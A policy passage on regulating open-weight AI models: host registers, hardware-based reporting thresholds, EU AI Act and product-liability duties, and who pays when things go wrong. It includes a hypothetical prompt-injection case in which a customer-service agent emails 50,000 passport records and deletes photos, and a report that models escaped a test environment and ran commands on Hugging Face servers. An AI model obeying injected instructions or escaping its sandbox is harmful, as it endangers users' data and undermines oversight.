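A regulator can try to find unregistered operators through the companies that supply their hardware. Whether this works depends largely on how much memory a model takes up. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, a model with 744 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GLM-5.3, takes up 372 gigabytes, and one with 9 billion takes up 4.5. A common type of AI accelerator, a chip built for running models, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the large model needs at least five of them and the small one fits on one.

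| Bits per parameter | 744 billion parameters | Accelerators needed for the weights | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | 19 | 18 GB |
| 8 | 744 GB | 10 | 9 GB |
| 4 | 372 GB | 5 | 4.5 GB |
| 2 | 186 GB | 3 | 2.25 GB |

Stored at four bits per weight, the large model nearly fills the memory of five accelerators, leaving 28 gigabytes for users' requests. A busy service would need more accelerators. Most organisations would rent that hardware, and the cloud company would have the customer's name, payment details and a record of the hours used. The small model fits on an ordinary laptop, and its user might download it once and then run it without contacting anyone again.

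How much a cloud company knows about a customer's model also depends on the service it sells. If the customer picks GLM-5.3 from the company's own catalogue, the company knows which model is in use and could report it automatically. If the customer rents bare machines and loads its own files, the company sees only that five accelerators are running around the clock, which could be for a chatbot or a weather simulation. The company could ask, but it would have to inspect the customer's data to check the answer, and confidential computing can make that impossible.

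A regulator could require cloud companies to report every customer who rents at least five such accelerators for more than a month. This rule would cover the large model at four bits per parameter but not at two, because the two-bit version needs only three accelerators. KIberblick's figure of 217 gigabytes for running GLM-5.3 works out at about 2.3 bits per parameter, and a version that size also fits on three accelerators. A desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory could run it too, though slowly. A deployment that used to need a rented server can then move to an office computer, where the cloud company has no rental to report.

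Compressing a model this heavily can keep an operator below the reporting limit, but it usually makes the model less accurate. Lowering the limit to three accelerators would cover more of these deployments, along with many more customers who aren't running a large language model at all. No limit on rented hardware would cover a model running on a laptop, and that gap matters more as small models improve.

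Companies that own their servers fall in between. They have no cloud provider to report on them. A chip seller may know where it shipped the accelerators but not which model now runs on them, and it may lose track of them after a resale.

### Who pays, and who can read the list

A register of every copy would mostly burden people who pose little danger. Hugging Face counted about 442,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 within weeks of its release. If only a tenth of those came from separate holders, and each spent half an hour on a form, registering that one model would take them about 22,000 hours. Many would be students who tried it once. Officials would have to check some 44,000 entries, most of which would soon be out of date.

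A duty on developers is much cheaper, since few companies train frontier models, but it can still burden smaller ones. NTIA, a US government agency, warned in its 2024 review of open-weight policy, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, that monitoring could be costly for small companies and that compulsory disclosures could expose trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues share the concern about secrets and add that a description of how a developer trained a dangerous model could help someone else build one. They want the register to be confidential where necessary.

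People also worry that a register would show thieves where to find weights. This objection is weak for a model that anyone can download, but much stronger for one in a controlled repository. A list of the hundred laboratories that hold the model would help a thief pick the one with the worst security. The register could record those holders without publishing their names.

Keeping a register secret from the public doesn't protect those listed on it from the government. An official with a list of companies that run Chinese models could pressure them to stop, without passing a law. McKernon and colleagues describe China's algorithm register as designed mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent disruption. A list of private users would be more dangerous in a country with such a register, since some people run a model at home precisely to keep their questions from the authorities.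 A register of commercial hosts would give officials less to abuse if it left out customers' names and requests.

The hardest objection to answer is that few people who plan to misuse a model would register. Someone who plans to use GLM-5.3 to break into a hospital's network has no reason to do so, and a fine for not registering adds little to the penalty for the attack. The law could still help after an arrest, because prosecutors can prove that someone failed to register more easily than they can prove what that person planned to do. But this works only if the duty to register is narrow enough to leave out hobbyists.

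These objections are strong against registering private users but much weaker against registering hosts. Hosts are easier to find, and they serve many of the people who use open-weight models. For example, OpenRouter's heavy traffic to Chinese open-weight models all goes through hosts. That traffic excludes people who run models on their own machines, so it doesn't show what share of total use a register of hosts would cover.

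A workable registration duty might apply to hosts that offer a model above a capability threshold to more than a set number of customers. Each host would file its legal name, a contact who can be reached at any hour, the models it runs and the models they derive from. It would update the entry when it added or dropped a model. Regulators could send test prompts, kept secret from hosts, to check that each host runs the models it lists. Large hosts already keep most of this information, so filing it should take only a few hours.

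A criminal could still avoid registered hosts by running a private copy, though for a large model that means paying for the hardware.

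## Duties and liability of those who run or host models

Registering hosts tells a regulator whom to contact, but that achieves little unless hosts are required to act. The original developer can't monitor, update or switch off other people's copies, so the debate has turned to the parties who still can. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web software project Drupal, argues that each party should be responsible for the choices it controls. The essay compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers have to pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

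Stout (2026) uses economics to reach a similar view in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. He argues that firms providing access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders" of misuse, the parties who can prevent it most cheaply, because they see how customers open accounts, pay and send requests. This reasoning fits hosts well but hardly applies to an organisation that runs a model only for itself.

The table shows what each party could do, whether or not any law requires it.

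| Duty | Repository | Modifier | Host | Organisation running its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check customers | Require a verified login | Gate its own upload | Check identity and payment | Control which staff have access |
| Keep logs | Uploads and downloads | Training data and changes | Accounts, requests and answers | Everything, including what the model did with company data |
| Maintain safeguards | Scan files and label uncensored models | Retest the model after changing it | Filter requests and answers | Limit the data and tools the model can reach |
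| Report incidents | Tampered or illegal files | Faults in its version | Abuse by customers | Harm to customers or staff |
| Pass on updates | Flag a faulty version | Rebuild from the corrected model | Switch every customer at once | Install the new version |
| Suspend | Remove the listing | Delete its upload | Close an account or drop the model | Turn the model off |

### Repositories

The EU's AI Act places most duties on a model's "provider". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give that role to the developer who uploads the model, so the repository that stores it isn't usually the provider. Repositories do have duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires sites to let people report illegal content. A site isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it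 finds out. But a model without safeguards isn't necessarily illegal, so a report about one may not oblige the site to do anything.

Repositories could check who downloads a model, and the model would still count as open-source under EU law. The European Commission accepts "user verification processes" as a reasonable security measure for open-source models, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

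The Drupal founder's essay also argues that distributors should be accountable for where files come from and whether anyone has tampered with them. According to Stout, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and run commands on Hugging Face's production servers. An intruder with enough access to such a repository might replace a popular model's files with altered ones. Users could detect the change if the developer had signed the originals with a key that the repository didn't hold.

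The evidence suggests that voluntary moderation by hosting sites works poorly. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable image models made to imitate particular people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% targeted women. These models broke the hosting sites' own terms. Outside researchers found them using public records, so the sites can clearly find them too. The sites seem to lack effort or incentive more than technology, though models that don't advertise their purpose would be harder to find.

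### Modifiers and the one-third rule

Most people who modify a model do not take on a provider's duties under the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change.

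Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the modifier's threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24. Someone who removes the safeguards by training the model on 10 million tokens uses about 4.2 × 10^18 operations, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Outsiders can't calculate Kimi K3's training compute, so if it counts as a systemic-risk model, the threshold for modifying it is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. On H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed and rented for $2 an hour, that much compute would cost about $4.6 million. Vonk estimated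 the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous changes need very little computing. Under the guidelines, however, compute is only an "indicative criterion", so a change that used little computing but greatly increased systemic risk could in principle meet the underlying test. But in its *General FAQ*, the European Commission presents the one-third figure as the test itself and says most fine-tuning will fall below it, so few modifiers would expect anything stricter. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

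A modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties for the new model, including notifying the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. But every developer of open weights can foresee that someone may remove the safeguards, so the original developer is the natural party to take that into account before release.

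After release, the developer may struggle to keep its risk assessment up to date. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not require modifiers to give the original provider any information. The law firm advises providers to use contracts that require modifiers to report changes and allow audits. That could work with a few business partners, but a developer that publishes weights under the MIT licence has no such contract with the thousands of people who download them.

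### Hosts and cloud companies

A host can check its customers, filter requests and close accounts, but the AI Act gives it few duties merely for running someone else's model. A developer can sometimes shift the provider's role to a downstream company. If it clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider.

The transparency duties in the Act's Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, despite the delays to other rules, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026). Among other things, chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and makers of generative systems must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Some generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking. Tse and colleagues note that people who run their own copy can leave the marks out.

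The United States has come close to requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) published the proposal, which also drew on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, would have had to run a "Customer Identification Program", which the department compared to know-your-customer rules in other industries. The proposal would also have let the government restrict access for foreign attackers.

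Commerce did not finalize the proposed rule before Biden left office, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unenacted.

The November 2026 rule on chips also requires some data centres to check their customers, mainly to find out where each customer and its parent company have their headquarters. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule covers changes of use after the chips arrive, so a data centre's owner must keep checking after buying them. The rule doesn't require owners to check what model a customer runs, and its threshold of about 760 H100s is far above the few chips needed to run one.

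Identity checks can fail even at a company with strong reasons to make them. According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a keen ordinary user could easily match. A small provider hosting open-weight models would probably do no better. But Anthropic did find the accounts, whereas nobody would have been monitoring the laboratories' use if they had run the model themselves.

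Resold access is another problem. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen attackers use cheap open models and illicitly resold access to other models. An identity check on the original account holder doesn't show who is sending the requests, so a host also has to look for unusual usage patterns.

### Organisations that run their own copy

An organisation that runs a model for itself has the most detailed records and the most direct control. A model may write a command to delete a database, but the command runs only if someone has given the software permission. The Drupal founder's essay therefore stresses permissions, human approval, logs and the ability to undo an action.

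The AI Act turns some of these precautions into duties for a "deployer", which broadly means an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- follow the system's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it
- monitor how it works, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months
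- suspend the system and notify the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use presents a serious enough risk
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the system's provider and then to the authorities

Public authorities must also check that a system is in the EU database before using it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments that delayed them date from 27 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the standards bodies missed their deadlines. By October, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

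The deployer rules assume that another company supplied the system. A firm that builds its own hiring tool from downloaded weights will generally be both provider and deployer, so it can't report an incident to a supplier and wait for advice. It will also have to meet the provider's heavier duties, including testing and documentation.

Article 26 doesn't expressly require anyone to install a newer version of a model. The duty to suspend a dangerous system could push operators to adopt a developer's fix, though only for high-risk uses.

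Monitoring is also hard to do well. In March 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, surveyed the difficulties in AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which doesn't measure how much harm monitoring prevents. With open weights, the evidence is also scattered. The operator may see that a model has started to behave strangely, while only the modifier knows what was in the training data. A legal duty to monitor could therefore produce many records that don't explain the model's behavior.

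### How a claim for damages works

Regulators can punish an organisation that breaks its duties, but an injured person usually wants compensation. The claim has to get through four steps:

1. **Duty.** The defendant must have owed the claimant some legal duty. This is easy to show for a company and its customers, and harder for a developer and a stranger who has never used its model.
2. **Negligence or defect.** In a negligence claim, the defendant must have failed to take reasonable care. In a strict product-liability claim, care doesn't matter, and the claimant has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect.
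3. **Cause.** The failure or defect must have led to the harm.
4. **Damage.** The law must compensate that kind of loss.

A later party's changes matter most when the court considers causation. If someone retrains a model and the retraining introduces the fault, the original developer can argue that its version would have done no harm. American courts may also treat another person's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the crime was foreseeable. A developer would struggle to argue that the removal of safeguards was unforeseeable, because Hugging Face lists thousands of models without them. But the claimant would still have to show that a careful developer would have withheld the weights or trained the model differently.

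American courts are also unsure whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let claims about the design of a chatbot app go ahead, including claims against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. A claimant could try the same argument against an open-weight developer. The parties settled, so no higher court has reviewed the ruling.

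### The EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Licence terms can't exclude liability to an injured person, so Moonshot's blanket disclaimer would not protect it from such a claim.

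The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a merged model for fun is exempt. However, a company that builds the same model into a commercial product is liable for defects in the model.

It is less clear how the exemption applies to a company like Z.AI, which gives its weights away while selling access to the same model. A court might regard the free release as a way of winning customers. The licence could also count against the developer. Under the AI Act, the Commission doesn't accept a licence as open-source if it requires users above a certain size to get a separate commercial agreement, as Kimi K3's does. That interpretation doesn't govern the directive, but a court could find it persuasive.

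Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. The one-third rule comes from guidelines on a different law, so a company could become a manufacturer by making a change that takes too little compute to give it duties as a model provider. However, where safety rules set no threshold of their own, the directive counts a change as substantial only if the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee it. If a developer's assessment predicted the removal of its safeguards, it might therefore be harder to treat the person who removed them as a new manufacturer.

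A company that merely uses a finished product is not its manufacturer, so Gomes's claim that deployers of modified models bear liability under the directive is too broad. A company may become a manufacturer if it builds the system itself, even for its own use. The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data.

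### One data breach

Suppose a travel company in Lyon launches a customer-service agent in March 2027. Its engineers download a fine-tuned version of GLM-5.3, which a small software firm has published for free, and run it on a server rented from a cloud company. The software firm fine-tuned the model to make it more helpful, but this also made it worse at ignoring instructions hidden in messages. Someone sends the agent a message containing such instructions, and it emails 50,000 customers' passport details to the sender and deletes the holiday photos that customers had stored on the site.

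| Party | What it could have done | What records it has |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Train the model to resist hidden instructions | Its own tests, but nothing about this copy |
| Hugging Face | Flag the modified version, if someone had reported the fault | The uploader's account, file hashes and download records |
| Software firm | Repeat the safety tests after training | Training data and any test results |
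| Cloud company | Little, since it rented out a bare machine | The customer's name, payments and network traffic |
| Travel company | Give the agent access to one customer's file at a time, and require approval for deletions | Messages, database queries and the agent's actions, if it logged them |

The travel company had the best chance of preventing the breach. It didn't need to know how the model was trained to see that a customer-service agent shouldn't be able to email out the whole database. The software firm could have prevented the fault more directly, but as long as the agent had those permissions, another faulty model or a different trick might have caused the same breach.

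The customers' options depend on the rule they use:

| Rule | Whom they could sue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The travel company, and the cloud company if it broke its own duties | Each customer has to show some damage |
| Product Liability Directive | The travel company, and perhaps the software firm | It covers the deleted photos but not the leak itself |
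| Negligence | In principle, anyone in the chain | Proving a duty, fault and cause for the more distant parties |
| AI Act | Nobody, because it gives no right to compensation | They can only complain to a regulator |

Data protection law gives the customers their strongest claim. The travel company decided how to use their data, and to escape liability it would have to prove that it was in no way responsible for the breach. The customers wouldn't need to prove how the model became faulty.

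The product claim is narrower. The travel company probably counts as the manufacturer because it built the agent for its own use. If the software firm published its model to attract clients, a court might decide that it acted commercially and so lost the exemption for free software. Z.AI has good defences because it released GLM-5.3 before the new directive applied and the fault arose from someone else's training.

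The AI Act would help the customers very little. Customer service is not a high-risk use, so Article 26 would not require the travel company to keep logs, even after December 2027. If the company had kept no logs, a court could not order it to produce any. The customers could still show that their photos were gone, but they might never learn which message triggered the breach or who sent it.

Customers of an American company might struggle to sue in federal court, because the Supreme Court requires claimants to show concrete harm. A leaked passport number that nobody has misused may not be enough.

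### The SAFE AI Act draft and safe harbours

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft would put more of the responsibility on developers by making them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Someone injured by an AI agent that acted on its own would then not have to work out which of several companies had been careless.

For open weights, the clause raises the question of whose model caused the harm. If the original developer were liable for every derivative, Z.AI could have been liable for a fault it didn't introduce and couldn't repair, had the Lyon case happened in the United States. If the developer's liability ended with the first modification, a trivial change could let it escape liability. A workable version might keep the developer liable for faults already in the weights it released and make the modifier liable for new ones. Proving who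 introduced a fault would require testing both versions, which is at least possible when the weights are public.

A safe harbour instead protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish specified information about their models. Supporters of such bills hope this protection will encourage disclosure. The risk is that companies will do only what the conditions require, while injured people lose their claims.

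The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) uses the same term for something different. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, the think tank proposes that they commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. This could increase the supply of American open weights, but it wouldn't protect laboratories from claims by injured people or help those people bring claims.

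A safe harbour could limit a host's liability for a customer's crimes if the host had taken the precautions that matter most after release, such as checking the customer's identity, keeping logs and acting promptly on warnings. A small host would then know what the law expected of it. It would also have a reason to keep records, which without the safe harbour could only be used against it.

### Operators who ignore the rules

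Most of these duties have no effect if the person renting the server in Lyon is a criminal using an uncensored model to break into the travel company. A criminal won't keep logs for the police, report incidents or restore the model's safeguards. Gomes concedes that liability gives commercial companies an incentive to behave well but does little about non-commercial misuse.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) replies that people make the same argument about guns, and governments still ban them. He adds that a criminal usually needs a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company to run them, and the law can reach both. He also argues that driving a dangerous model underground would make it unattractive to ordinary users. He considers offshore services the main gap and wants the United States and China to cooperate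 on closing it.

The argument is convincing for very large models, which people usually run on rented hardware, but weaker for a model that fits on a laptop. The comparison with guns is also limited, because deleting a file, unlike confiscating a gun, may leave many other copies. A ban would most easily deter ordinary companies, which were never the main danger.

Duties on operators are worthwhile even if they don't stop determined criminals. In the original Lyon case, nobody at the travel company meant any harm, and a simple limit on the agent's permissions would have prevented most of the damage. The same limit would help against an outside attacker, whatever model the attacker used. According to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

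This reasoning doesn't carry over to a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, because a lawsuit afterwards would do little good. The Drupal founder's essay favours publishing weights by default, but would let a government block a release on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 the founder had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that threshold, but thought one eventually would.
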